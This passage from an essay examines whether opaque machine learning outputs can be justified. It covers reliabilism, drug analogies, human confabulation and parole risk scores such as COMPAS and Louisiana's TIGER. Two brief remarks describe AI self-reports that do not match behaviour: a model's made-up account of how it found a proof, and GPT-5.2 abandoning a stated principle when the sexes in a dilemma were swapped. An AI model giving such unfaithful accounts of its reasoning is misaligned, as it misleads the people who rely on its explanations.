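A proof assistant checks proofs mechanically. In a language such as Lean, an author writes the statement to be proved and a series of steps, and a small program checks whether every step follows from axioms, definitions or earlier results by a fixed set of rules. If one step fails, the program rejects the proof. The result doesn't depend on whether the author was a mathematician or a neural network, or on how the author came up with the idea.

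Suppose a language model writes a Lean proof of a conjecture that mathematicians had been unable to settle, and Lean's proof checker accepts it. The proof shows that the conjecture is true, even if the model's account of how it found the proof is entirely made up.

People still have to check that the Lean statement means what they intend, because a valid proof of the wrong statement is no use. They may also want more insight than a long list of valid steps provides.

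A system trained on human-provided labels can justify an output that comes with something people can check. Suppose a network has learned from labelled examples to guess solutions to a logic problem called 3-SAT. The problem is to decide whether many variables can each be set to true or false so that they satisfy a long list of conditions, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". When the network claims that a list has a solution and prints one, anyone can check the solution against each condition. If it satisfies them all, it justifies the claim, even if the network found it by a shortcut that nobody understands.

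A risk prediction can't come with a proof of this kind. Lean could verify that Georgia's formula, with its constant set to zero, gives the 25-year-old a score of 0.386. CORELS can prove that no other list of rules built from the same conditions has a lower total on its training data. Both proofs are about calculations and would hold even if the scores bore no relation to who was later arrested.

The prediction does not follow logically from the man's record, because two men with identical records can differ in whether they are later arrested. New information can also change a prediction without revealing a mistake in it, whereas a theorem remains proved whatever anyone learns later. Adding gang membership to the 25-year-old's record raised his score from 0.386 to 0.521, and both scores were calculated correctly from the facts supplied.

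Waiting to see whether the man is arrested wouldn't prove the score right either, since a score of 0.386 is compatible with both outcomes. Even if a language model added a sensible and faithful paragraph about youth and reoffending, the score would still need support from other people's cases, which show how often men with similar scores were arrested.

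## Whether a good track record can replace reasons

People often trust a judgement because whoever made it has a good track record. A hatchery didn't need its chicken sexers to say how they recognised a male chick, because it could count their mistakes. If a good record is enough to trust a chicken sexer, it might also be enough to trust a machine learning system's diagnosis or risk score, and nobody would need to find the system's reasons.

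### Reliabilism

The philosopher Alvin Goldman defended a general theory of this kind, called process reliabilism. It holds that a belief is justified if it came from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. The believer doesn't have to know how the process works. Someone who sees that a door is closed is justified in believing it because eyesight is usually accurate about such things, even though she can't explain how her brain reached that conclusion.

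Smart, James and colleagues (2020), in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, borrow an example in which a novice and an expert birdwatcher both correctly identify a pink-spotted flycatcher. The novice guessed, so under reliabilism only the expert's belief is justified, even if all he can say in its defence is that he knows his birds. Smart and colleagues think that people who rely on opaque machine learning systems have implicitly adopted reliabilism.

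Goldman compared a reliable process to a reliable espresso machine. If a reliable machine made today's good cup, tomorrow's is more likely to be good too than if a bad machine made it by luck. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) applied this idea to computer simulations, which take too many steps for anyone to check. On their theory, computational reliabilism, a person is justified in believing a result if a reliable simulation produced it.

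They also added a requirement. Goldman's theory lets people rely on a process without any evidence that it is reliable, whereas Durán and Formanek expect researchers to give reasons for thinking so. They list four sources of such reasons:

- tests of whether the program solves its equations correctly and whether its results match measurements
- agreement between models built in different ways
- a history of successes and failures
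- expert knowledge, which they consider weak on its own.

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extended the theory to machine learning. Agreement between models is weaker evidence in machine learning, because models that learned from the same biased labels tend to make the same mistakes. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) states the theory's conclusion cautiously, saying that a system's reliability gives people "defeasible reasons" to act on its outputs, which are reasons that can stop holding when more information comes in.

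A system can score highly on test cases without being reliable in this sense. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, discusses a neural network that sorted photographs of faces into criminals and non-criminals with about 95 per cent accuracy. He denies that it was reliable, because its accuracy came almost entirely from matching facial traits between the training and test photographs, and no body of scientific knowledge connected those traits with crime. He seems right, but his verdict makes reliabilism less independent of reasons than it first appeared. To reject the network, Durán has to know roughly what it responded to and judge that this was a bad basis for calling someone a criminal.

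### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

The best-known argument for judging systems by their results comes from medicine. As Buijsman (2023) recounts in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, the philosopher Alex John London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for half a century though its mechanism is still uncertain. Theories have sometimes misled doctors. Surgeons long performed radical mastectomies because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer returning, until trials showed that less drastic operations worked as well. London concludes that hospitals should choose diagnostic systems the way they choose drugs, by how well they work.

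Buijsman replies that a diagnostic system, unlike a drug, takes over part of a doctor's decision-making, where people expect reasons. A doctor may not know how lithium works, but she can explain why she prescribed it, for example by saying that it helped patients with similar symptoms. This reply is weaker than it looks, because she could give the same sort of reason for following the system, namely that it was right about most earlier patients.

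A better reply is that drug trials and the usual tests of label-trained systems measure different things. In a drug trial, researchers give the drug to some patients and not to others, then count how many in each group recover. Developers usually test a label-trained system by checking whether its outputs match the labels on past cases. The pneumonia models that associated asthma with a lower risk of death did well on such a test, but if hospitals had used them in a trial to decide whom to admit, patients with asthma would probably have died at home. Good results on past labels are therefore not equivalent to a successful drug trial, unless people only want the system to match the labels.

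### Serious errors and high stakes

The philosopher Paul Humphreys objected that a success rate doesn't measure how bad the failures are. Suppose a face-recognition program has identified suspects correctly for years and then picks out an innocent person. One mistake hardly changes the rate, but Humphreys thought that one this serious could be reason enough to stop treating the program as reliable.

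Durán answers that people should first run the program again under similar conditions to find out whether the error was random. If the error doesn't recur, it was bad luck and they can keep their confidence in the program. If it does, they need to find out which of their grounds for trusting the program was wrong or missing. In one of his examples, a system for detecting prescription drug misuse wrongly flagged a woman because her pets' prescriptions were recorded under her name.

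Rerunning most label-trained classifiers reveals little, because fixed weights give the same output for the same input. Almost any serious error would recur and so count as systematic. In the case of the pets, a second run would have flagged the woman again. To find the fault, somebody had to know which prescriptions had counted against her or ask her about them.

Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, argue that the required success rate should rise with the moral stakes. A simple calculation shows why. Let p be the chance that an output is right, G the benefit of acting on a right one and L the loss from acting on a wrong one. Acting does more good than harm on average when

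pG > (1 − p)L, or equivalently p > L / (L + G)

If the loss equals the benefit, p only has to exceed 0.5. If the loss is nine times the benefit, p has to exceed 0.9, and if it is 99 times, p has to exceed 0.99. The system's record helps to estimate p, but people have to decide how bad each kind of mistake is.

Schmidt and Blatt also argue that reliability belongs to the person and the machine together. When a rescue robot's screen displays "door, 100%", a novice may feel certain there is a door, while someone who knows the robot's limits will be more careful. The same output can therefore lead to a justified belief in one person and an unjustified belief in another. Few users can assess this reliability themselves, so Schmidt and Blatt want independent certifiers to do it, using the developers' account of the main design choices and known problems. The certifiers would need some information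 about how the system works, so even this approach doesn't rely on results alone.

### From a group's rate to one person

A success rate describes a group of cases, and every case belongs to many groups. The COVID classifier that relied partly on annotations on X-rays was much less accurate than its average for patients in the newer collection who didn't have COVID. A patient in that group who heard only the average would trust a positive result far too much. The philosophers Earl Conee and Richard Feldman called this the generality problem in 1998, because reliabilism doesn't specify how broadly to describe the process whose success rate matters. The past cases in a narrower group are more like the patient's, but there are fewer of them, and a group that contains only this patient has no track record.

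Even when everyone accepts the rate, it can seem the wrong kind of support for a decision against somebody. In 1977 the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, only 499 of whom had paid. The organisers sue one spectator, with no evidence except these numbers. He more likely than not didn't pay, with a probability of 0.501, but few people think he should lose. If 990 spectators had got in without paying, the organisers would have far better grounds for believing that he was one of them, but their evidence would be exactly the same if he were one of the ten who paid.

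Smart and colleagues explain such cases by separating the justification of beliefs from the justification of decisions. They accept that reliability can justify believing a system's output. For decisions that seriously affect people, they also require moral justification, so the person affected must be able to challenge the decision and somebody must be answerable for it. A system might correctly report the rate of re-arrest among 10,000 prisoners, but it can't explain why one of them is likely to be arrested again, and that prisoner can't give it new information about extenuating circumstances. Smart and colleagues therefore want organisations to surround such systems with a moral "wrapper" of human procedures.

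They blame the problem on opacity, which is only part of the cause. Georgia's parole formula is almost entirely public, and it can't consider extenuating circumstances either. A person can sometimes successfully challenge an opaque system's output by showing that a fact was wrong. The recommended procedures would help in both situations, provided someone has the authority to change the decision.

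### Reasons supplied by people

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, go further and argue that people can trust an opaque system if it is reliable and they can justify it morally. They think that explanation methods are meant to reveal the real motives for a result (motivating reasons) but don't, and that the people affected are owed a good reason for it (a normative reason). Humans have to supply this reason, because data about the world can't settle which moral principle to adopt. Majority opinion can't settle it either, since slavery was wrong however many people supported it.

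Their model is an appeal court. In the United States, an appeal court usually accepts the trial court's findings of fact and examines whether the judge made legal errors and gave sound reasons. Even if the appeal judges suspect that the trial judge, a former prosecutor, favours the police, they review the written reasons, not the judge's psychology. Similarly, if a judge has to decide whether "navigable waters" in a statute includes wetlands, the quality of the judge's arguments doesn't depend on whether the judge wants to protect wetlands.

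Babic and colleagues apply this to a patient called Tom, whom an automated system has put near the end of the queue for a kidney. LIME or SHAP could give him a list of influential features, but no moral reason for his place. To give him one, the people in charge would have to consider how much he needs a kidney, how likely a transplant is to succeed, whether he could cope with surgery, and how long and how well he would live compared with other patients. They might also insist that race and religion should never count, whatever the consequences.

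In a more extreme version, the queue has 50 Black patients aged 21 to 30 in good health and 50 white patients aged 51 to 60 in poor health. The system puts all the white patients first, and Tom, who is Black, is 57th. Babic and colleagues find it hard to see how anyone could justify this. A hospital might still argue that the sickest patients should come first, so even here, whether the ranking is justified depends on which moral standard people accept.

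Babic and colleagues then suppose that a series of coin flips had produced the same queue. Someone could defend such an unequal outcome by saying that the procedure was neutral. They think random selection might be right for scarce vaccines in an emergency, but would normally be wrong for organs. They don't decide in general whether a justification should concern the procedure, the outcome or both.

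Another of their examples shows how a justification can fail after people start using it. During a flu outbreak, a hospital decides to treat the sickest patients first and then finds that it refuses Black patients four times as often as white ones. Its reason may still hold if the white patients are sicker, but if the hospital's measure of sickness misses more sick Black patients, the reason no longer supports what the hospital is doing. If the hospital then switches to treating the poorest first, the overall numbers may look balanced, but it would still have to explain why it changed the rule halfway through.

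Babic and colleagues want justifications for only some outputs. An automated stock trade needs none, but a patient refused scarce treatment may have a right to one. In cases between these, people could apply for a justification, much as they apply for an appeal. Requiring justifications would force decision-makers to state something others can criticise, give society a chance to reconsider its rules, and show respect for the people who lose out.

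### Good reasons that cover bad decisions

Babic and colleagues admit that a justification can also be "a sort of opiate for the masses", used to placate people. This is a serious problem for their view, because a hospital could probably find a respectable reason for giving a patient almost any place in the queue, whatever actually determined that place.

One of their own examples is a system for allocating organs that is fair and fully transparent, except that it cuts a patient's chances by a tenth if the patient drives a red sports car. They use it to show that understanding a system doesn't always increase trust in it. But if the system were opaque, the rule could go unnoticed. Suppose ten of the 1,000 patients in the queue drove such cars, and each would otherwise have a 30 per cent chance of a kidney this year. The rule would lower the expected number of kidneys for these ten patients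 from 3 to 2.7. No review of the year's outcomes would reveal so small a difference, and any of the ten who complained would receive a sensible statement about need and survival.

Babic had earlier used a similar example to argue against post hoc explanations. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Explanation and justification in partial view AI models*, a report on a 2022 panel, he imagined a court clerk who said that a judge had denied parole because the prisoner was wearing an orange shirt. The clerk had invented this rationale afterwards, and it explained little. An assault in prison would have been a far better reason, but citing it would have revealed no more about why the judge refused. If the shirt was the real cause, the judge may also refuse the next prisoner, who has assaulted nobody.

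In a footnote, Babic and colleagues accept that an appeal court would want to know if the trial judge had taken a bribe. They treat this as an extreme exception, but if only the stated reasons count and those reasons are sound, it is hard to see why a bribe should matter. It presumably matters because both sides were entitled to a decision based on the law, and because a corrupt judge can't be trusted with later cases. The same concerns apply to a system that ranks patients in a reasonable order for an irrelevant reason.

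The coin flips raise the same problem. They justify Tom's place only if someone flipped the coins, which is a claim about what caused the result. That claim would be easy to doubt here, because a fair random procedure would put all fifty white patients first only about once in 10²⁹ attempts.

Babic and colleagues could reply that their account already includes the procedure and the overall pattern of results. Looking at patterns does expose some bad systems, such as the health program that gave sicker Black patients the same scores as healthier white ones. But people find only the patterns they look for. Moral argument can show that need and survival are good grounds for allocating kidneys, but finding out whether the system used those grounds in Tom's case requires testing it.

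### Knowing the considerations but not the weights

Scott Robbins, a philosopher whose 2019 paper Babic and colleagues largely support, argues that such checks would make machine learning pointless. He thinks only decisions that could harm someone need explanations, which excludes the moves of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. When a decision could cause harm, he argues, an explanation is useful only if people can tell which considerations are acceptable. But if they can, they could write those considerations into an ordinary program and would not need machine learning.

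Babic and colleagues answer that people may know the right considerations without knowing how much each should count. A law school might agree to judge applicants only by their college grades and admission test scores, but not know how to weight the two to best identify talented students. Machine learning could estimate the weights. Buijsman adds in a 2023 chapter that people can often judge whether someone acted for good reasons even when they can't write down rules for acting well. For example, they can recognise a good driver but would struggle to fully describe how to drive.

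These replies show that machine learning can be useful even when people know what should count, but not that the weights it finds are acceptable. Asthma is a proper consideration when a hospital decides whether to admit someone with pneumonia, but the models weighted it in the wrong direction. The law school would also have to choose and defend a label for "talented", such as first-year marks or passing the bar exam.

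### Accuracy and the people who use it

London's argument assumes that more accurate systems lead to better results. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) challenges this assumption because, in high-stakes settings, a person usually makes the final decision after seeing the system's output, and may reject good advice or accept bad advice.

In one experiment, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Those working alone were right 55.5 per cent of the time. Those who also saw the answers of a system with 86 per cent accuracy were right only 53.9 per cent of the time, because they kept their own answer in 72 per cent of disagreements. In another study, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with the help of an AI system. Recruiters whose system was 85 per cent accurate did worse than those whose system was 75 per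 cent accurate, apparently because they relied too much on the system and made less effort themselves.

The evidence that explanations solve these problems is mixed. Counterfactuals and lists of influential features have made little or no difference to how well people use a system's advice. In a few studies, explanations designed to make the advice easier to check reduced overreliance and improved results. Buijsman suspects that the usual methods fail because they don't help people understand the system. This is plausible, since people who saw such explanations were no better at predicting the system's outputs. But most of his case for better explanations rests on what they might achieve. He also accepts that if an opaque system still leads to better results despite these difficulties, its results give no reason to reject it. As systems become more accurate, people lose less by copying them,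 which weakens the part of his case that depends on results.

Some of Buijsman's other arguments don't depend on how accurate the system is. Someone who disputes the reasoning behind a decision rather than the facts has to know what the reasoning was. People also need to know how institutions decide in order to plan their lives and argue for their own interests. Buijsman draws on several philosophers who hold that this knowledge matters even if the outcomes would be the same without it.

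He accepts that opaque systems can have a role in high-stakes decisions. But he thinks people must be able to explain the final decision, so the system's output should be clearly distinct from it.

| Setting | What the system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected sepsis | Suggests possible diagnoses and further tests | Doctors make the diagnosis from test results they understand |
| Breast cancer screening | Examines each scan independently of one radiologist, and either can send the patient for more tests | Doctors diagnose the patients sent for tests |
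| Health insurance | Approves claims that score above a threshold | Employees assess all other claims without AI help and can explain a rejection |

In the insurance example, a rejected claimant can ask the employee for the reasons, and the system played no part in the employee's assessment. But the system determined who had to wait for that assessment, and there may be nobody who can explain why. Similarly, the sepsis system may affect which tests doctors don't run. These effects are less serious than an unexplained rejection or diagnosis, although a missing test can matter a great deal. Buijsman's solution also depends on people being able to give the real reasons for their own decisions.

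### How well people know their own reasons

Psychologists have found that people are often wrong about their reasons. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a study in which 52 shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. Of the shoppers, 40 per cent chose the pair on the far right and 12 per cent the pair on the far left. None of them mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the researchers asked about it, almost all denied that it had influenced them.

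Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues went further in 2005 by getting people to explain choices they hadn't made. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. In some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give people the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed the switch immediately in only 13 per cent of these trials. Including those who later said they had suspected something raised the figure to no more than 26 per cent. Some explained their choice by pointing to a feature, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had. Psychologists call the failure to notice the switch "choice blindness" and the sincere invention of reasons "confabulation".

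These were quick choices with little at stake, and a judge who writes a long opinion may do better. But a 2012 study found the same effect with moral questions. Hall, Johansson and a colleague surveyed 160 people about moral issues and secretly reversed two of each person's answers. When asked to discuss their answers, 69 per cent accepted at least one of the reversed ones, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had first said.

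Zerilli and three colleagues use evidence of this kind in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) to argue that critics of opaque systems apply a double standard. They warn that regulators who expect more of machines than of judges and officials may set an unhelpfully high standard. Babic and colleagues agree that the human mind is "much like a black box".

The comparison could equally support demanding more from people. If officials often misreport their reasons, an institution might require them to decide similar cases without seeing irrelevant details, or might compare their decisions with their stated rules. The institution could test a machine in the same ways, and more easily, because it can change one feature of a case and run the system again, whereas a person may remember the first version.

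Uwe Peters offers a different reply in *Explainable AI Lacks Regulative Reasons* (2022). He argues that people who give reasons often then adjust their thoughts and actions to fit them. Suppose a manager says that she rejected an applicant for lack of experience. If she is later tempted to hire somebody with even less experience, her earlier statement gives her a reason to hesitate and her colleagues grounds to object. Her statement can therefore help predict her next decision even if it was wrong about the first. A post hoc explanation of a machine learning system's output has no such effect. If LIME attributes a lending system's refusal to the applicant's income, that doesn't make the system rely on income in future.

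Choice blindness provides some evidence for Peters's view. In an experiment published in 2018, Thomas Strandberg and colleagues secretly reversed some of the answers that 140 people had given to political questions. People's attitudes shifted towards the false answers, and the shift was considerably larger among those who had given arguments for them. The shift was still present a week later. Giving an invented reason can therefore change what someone later thinks, although in this case it moved people towards views they had not originally held.

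Language models are harder to classify. A model that states a principle can follow it later in the same conversation because its earlier words are part of its input, but nothing guarantees that it will follow the principle in a separate conversation. GPT-5.2, for example, dropped its principle against taking active measures when researchers swapped the sexes of the victims in the car dilemma.

An institution can impose the commitment from outside. A lender could announce that it refuses applicants only if their income is too low to cover the repayments, check every refusal against that rule, and reverse any that break it. The classifier might still rely on postcodes, but no applicant with enough income would be refused a loan because of their postcode. The lender would also have to check the approvals, since the system could approve applicants from richer districts whose incomes were too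 low.

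## Risk scores in parole and sentencing

Parole boards and judges in many places consider a risk score before deciding how long someone stays in prison. A prisoner who asks why his score is high may get no answer because the formula is secret or too complex for anyone to follow. Publishing the formula would fix the first problem, and using a simpler model would fix the second. But even a short, public formula may include nothing about the prisoner as he is now, because it covers only his past and how people with similar pasts behaved.

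In prisons, complexity is usually the smallest of these obstacles. Most of the models in use are fairly simple linear ones, much like Georgia's, according to idw's *Im Zweifel für das geringere Risiko* (2026), a German press release about a study of risk scores.

### A secret formula

COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, is the best-known secret score. The American company Northpointe, now called equivant, created it in 1998 to help plan rehabilitation. Courts later began to use it for bail and sentencing, and in State v. Loomis the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider it. COMPAS places people on a scale from 1 to 10, where 1 to 4 is low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Northpointe has published the outline of its scale for violent crime:

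risk = −w₁(age) − w₂(age at first arrest) + w₃(history of violence) + w₄(problems with education and work) + w₅(history of noncompliance)

The company treats the weights as a trade secret.

*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) compared two people arrested for petty theft in Florida. Brisha Borden, who was 18 and Black, had grabbed a child's bicycle and scooter with a friend, and the two dropped them when a woman gave chase. Her record consisted of juvenile misdemeanours. Vernon Prater, who was 41 and white, had shoplifted tools worth $86.35, and had earlier served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery. Borden's risk score was 8 and Prater's was 3. Two years later Borden had no new charges, while Prater was in prison for stealing thousands of dollars' worth of electronics.

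This pair shows how secrecy keeps outsiders from checking why two scores differ, though a single pair doesn't show how often COMPAS is wrong. In the published outline, youth raises the score, so Borden's age may account for much of the difference. In Georgia, anyone could test that guess by multiplying the age gap by the published weight. Nobody outside the company can do so for Borden, because the COMPAS weights are secret.

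Keeping a risk score's formula secret does more harm when the information entered into it is wrong. In 2017 the legal scholar Rebecca Wexler described the case of Glenn Rodríguez, a New York prisoner with a nearly perfect record of rehabilitation. The board denied him parole, partly because of a high COMPAS score. He found a wrong answer on his assessment, but he didn't know how much it counted, so he couldn't show the board what difference it had made.

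### Two standards of fairness

Angwin and colleagues obtained COMPAS scores for over 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and looked up who faced new charges within two years. Of those whom COMPAS had rated likely to reoffend, 61 per cent did. Only 20 per cent of the people it predicted would commit a violent crime went on to do so. The table gives the results for any new offence by race, counting a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending.

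| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Rated medium or high, among those who did not reoffend | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Rated low, among those who did reoffend | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Reoffended, among those rated medium or high | 63% | 59% |

Angwin and colleagues saw bias in the two middle rows. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely to get a medium or high score as white defendants who did not reoffend. Northpointe disputed the analysis and relied on figures like those in the last row. Defendants with a medium or high score had roughly the same chance of reoffending whatever their race, so in the company's view a judge could interpret the score the same way for everybody.

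Both sets of figures are correct. In 2017 the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed that a score generally can't meet both standards when one group reoffends more often than the other. Let p be the share of a group who reoffend, M the share of those reoffenders whom the score misses, and V the share of flagged people who really do reoffend. The share of non-reoffenders whom the score wrongly flags is then

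F = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − V) / V] × (1 − M)

Suppose a score catches the same share of reoffenders in two groups, and the same share of the people it flags reoffend. If the groups reoffend at different rates, the score must wrongly flag different shares of the people who don't reoffend. For example, take two groups of 1,000 people, with 500 reoffenders in the first and 400 in the second. In both groups the score catches 70 per cent of the reoffenders, and 70 per cent of the people it flags reoffend. In the first group it correctly flags 350 people and wrongly flags 150, which is 30 per cent of the 500 who don't reoffend. In the second it correctly flags 280 and wrongly flags 120, which is 20 per cent of the 600 who don't. All three rates can be equal across the groups only if the groups reoffend at the same rate or the score never flags anyone wrongly.

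A court could make the wrongful flags equal by using a higher cut-off for one race, but then two defendants with the same score would be treated differently because of their race. The calculation doesn't show which inequality is worse. It also uses reoffending rates as if they were accurate, although they come from arrests and charges, which are proxy labels and partly reflect where police look for crime.

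Publishing the weights would not have ended this dispute, since the readable rules that CORELS found for the same county had similar error rates by race. Angwin and colleagues also found that Black defendants were 45 per cent more likely to get a higher score, even after allowing for age, sex, criminal history and later offences. Something else on the questionnaire may have been responsible, and published weights would have let a defendant's lawyer look for it.

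### How Louisiana built TIGER

Louisiana's TIGER score (Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry) raises the problem of grounds more sharply than COMPAS does. It grew out of a 2014 federial initiative to reduce prison populations, according to an investigation by ProPublica and Verite News. The state corrections department and researchers at Louisiana State University developed it with a $1.75 million federal grant. Keith Nordyke, a lawyer who helped create it, said it was meant to identify the prisoners most likely to return to prison and give them extensive counselling, therapy and job training.

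LSU's *Justice Reinvestment* (2021) describes how TIGER's developers used 15 years of records on what happened to more than 100,000 people after Louisiana released them. The developers put TIGER's accuracy at 80 per cent or more, compared with 62 per cent for the state's previous tool, which had 13 questions. The article doesn't define accuracy, but if it means the share of forecasts that were correct, the old tool was barely better than forecasting that nobody would return. That forecast would have been right 58 per cent of the time, because about 42 per cent of released prisoners returned within five years. An accuracy of 80 per cent would be far better than COMPAS achieved in Florida, and a figure in a university news article isn't enough evidence for it.

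The factors in the score include the person's crimes, work history, age at first arrest, marijuana convictions and earlier parole revocations. None of them records what a prisoner has done to rehabilitate himself.

That omission makes some sense for a tool that assigns treatment. New arrivals' histories can tell prison staff a lot about who needs the most help, and a high score then brings a prisoner more services. Low scores also helped some people get out. A low TIGER score calculated for his parole hearing was part of the case for Andrew Hundley, who was released on parole in 2016 after 19 years in prison for a murder he committed at 15. According to LSU, students at its law clinic went on using low scores to argue for other prisoners.

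Nordyke was struck that none of the second-degree murderers in the data had returned to prison. A board that judged prisoners by the seriousness of their crimes might never have guessed this. But earlier boards had presumably released only the murderers they trusted most, many of them old men by then, so the figure is weak evidence of how the others would have behaved if released. The pneumonia data misled people in a similar way, because it recorded how asthma patients fared after extra care.

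### A condition for parole

Officials began using TIGER in parole decisions in 2018. The old rule, which appears in the text of the Louisiana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 5* (2024), required a low-risk rating, among other conditions, for parole by majority vote, but a unanimous panel could release someone with a worse rating. The bill became Act 11, which requires a unanimous vote and a low-risk rating in every case.

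Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest Act 11 (SB 5)* (2024) lists the other conditions, which include three years without a major disciplinary offence, 100 hours of pre-release classes where the prison offers them, any drug treatment the prisoner needs, and either a high school equivalency certificate or a course in literacy, basic education or job skills. The law therefore considers a prisoner's efforts, but they cannot make up for a moderate risk score.

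Act 11 requires a rating from a validated instrument that the head of the corrections department has approved, but it doesn't name TIGER or define low risk. Whoever sets the boundary between low and moderate risk therefore decides how many people can ask for parole, which is a choice about how much risk the public should bear. The Act lets prosecutors review a prisoner's score before a hearing but adds no procedure for the prisoner to challenge it.

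The rule took effect on 1 August 2024. Louisiana Legislature's *§574.22. Parole ineligibility* (2024) bars parole, with a few exceptions, for people who commit offences from that date on, so the score matters mainly to those already serving time for earlier crimes. The corrections department told ProPublica that about 13,000 people, nearly half the state's prisoners, had moderate or high ratings, though some of them could not have applied for parole anyway. Seven national experts said that no other state used scores to automatically exclude large parts of its prison population from parole.

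Louisiana's *RS 15:574.2* still contained the low-risk condition in July 2026. Sonja Starr, a law professor at the University of Chicago, thinks it may breach the constitutional ban on making a sentence harsher after the crime, because prisoners had a chance of parole when courts sentenced them and can't lower the score through good behaviour. News outlets don't seem to have reported any ruling on that argument by December 2026.

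### Two men with moderate scores

Calvin Alexander was due to appear before the parole board in September 2024. He was 70, nearly blind and in a wheelchair, and had served more than half of a 20-year sentence for drug offences. He had taken anger management classes, learned a trade, enrolled in drug treatment and kept a clean disciplinary record. Two months before the hearing, prison officials wrote to say that he was no longer eligible, because TIGER rated him a moderate risk.

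His history of parole violations counted heavily. While on parole for a 1994 conviction for drug possession, he had been drinking and had stayed out after curfew. He told ProPublica that prisoners had no idea how the scores worked, so secrecy was part of the problem. If the department had sent him every weight with the letter, he would have known how much the old violations counted against him, but he still couldn't have changed them. The formula also didn't consider his current age, his illness or his work in prison.

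Alonzo Allen had the same TIGER rating and a similar criminal history. In 2012 a court had sentenced him to 40 years for drug offences and carrying a gun. His parole had been revoked twice, and guards had written him up for contraband, including a pencil sharpener and $2 worth of sugar. In 2021 he could still make his case to the parole board. The warden told the board that Allen had worked hard on his addictions and had kept taking classes after they could no longer shorten his sentence. A board member, Alvin Roche' Jr., asked whether the rating might be wrong. Allen said he thought it was, and the board voted unanimously to release him. Nearly four years later he was sober, was working full time as a truck driver and had not broken the terms of his parole.

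Allen's success doesn't prove the score was wrong, because a moderate rating is compatible with either outcome. But the warden's evidence concerned facts the score left out, and those facts might place Allen in a much safer group than his rating alone did.

One good outcome also doesn't show that the board judged such evidence well. A fairer test would compare the reoffending rate of all the moderate-rated people the board released between 2018 and 2024 with the rate among low-rated parolees. If the two rates were close, the board had been picking out safe people whom TIGER could not identify, and the new law would now be keeping people like them in prison.

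The law's defenders also argue that a score saves time. State senator Patrick McMath, who wrote the bill, told a committee that hopeless applications were delaying the prisoners who most deserved release. The board's reports don't show a growing backlog of that kind, because the number of cases it heard had already fallen by 40 per cent between 2016 and 2023. The board's chair, Sheryl Ranatza, defended the reforms on grounds of public safety. Public safety is a better reason for a cut-off, but Alexander's sentence ends in about five years whatever his score, and he would then leave prison without parole supervision.

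### Why fewer people get parole

In a later analysis, ProPublica compared Governor Jeff Landry's first two years in office with the two years before.

| | Two years before January 2024 | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Parole hearings | 1,785 | 714 |
| Prisoners paroled | 858 | 185 |
| Paroles per 100 hearings | 48 | 26 |

If the board had kept granting parole at the old rate, it would have freed about 343 people in 714 hearings. The fall in hearings therefore accounts for roughly three-quarters of the drop in paroles, and a stricter board accounts for the rest.

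TIGER accounts for some of the missing hearings. The board cancelled at least 70 because of risk scores between August and mid-December 2024, and other prisoners presumably were never given a hearing date. But the Act also tripled the period of good conduct a prisoner needs, and prisoners convicted of violent or sexual crimes now generally wait longer to reapply. Francis Abbott, the board's executive director, pointed to reforms in 2017 that had made many more non-violent offenders eligible. Once those people had gone home, he explained, fewer prisoners applied and the board was left with harder cases. The decline before 2023 supports his explanation. The published figures don't separate these effects, so we can't tell how much of the collapse TIGER caused.

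The board is also stricter partly because of its members. Landry had appointed five of the seven, and one vote is now enough to block a release. Over five years, 22.2 per cent of people freed on parole return to prison, compared with 40.3 per cent of those who serve their full terms. This difference can't be taken as the effect of parole itself, because boards try to release the safer prisoners.

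The Crime and Justice Institute, a research organisation, forecasts that Louisiana's rollback of parole will double the state's prison population by 2034 and require about $2 billion of new prisons (reported in Webster, Maldonado and Alcantara, 2026, *Louisiana's Tough-on-Crime Policies Stand to Cost Taxpayers Millions More*). The forecast covers the whole rollback, and the risk score is one part of it.

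### Equally accurate formulas that disagree

Even a public formula may be one of many that would have performed equally well. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) examines how much this matters for RisCanvi, a score that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. RisCanvi is a logistic regression with 43 features. Twenty are fixed, such as age at first crime, and 23 can change during a sentence, such as education level. Staff take the resulting low, medium or high rating into account in their evaluations, which judges consider when they rule on parole.

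Singh and Castillo counted someone as a reoffender if he went back to prison for a crime committed within five years of release, rather than using arrests as labels. A return to prison isn't enough to show this, because some people return to serve time for crimes that predate their first sentence. They worked with specialists at the Catalan justice department to turn the legal rules into a program that labelled 17,542 releases, 17 times as many as in RisCanvi's own training data.

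They then trained formulas with whole-number weights, and required that progress in prison could never raise anyone's score. They collected 78 formulas that would each have been a reasonable choice, since all were within about one percentage point of the best in training and had similarly small gaps in error rates between groups defined by age, sex and nationality.

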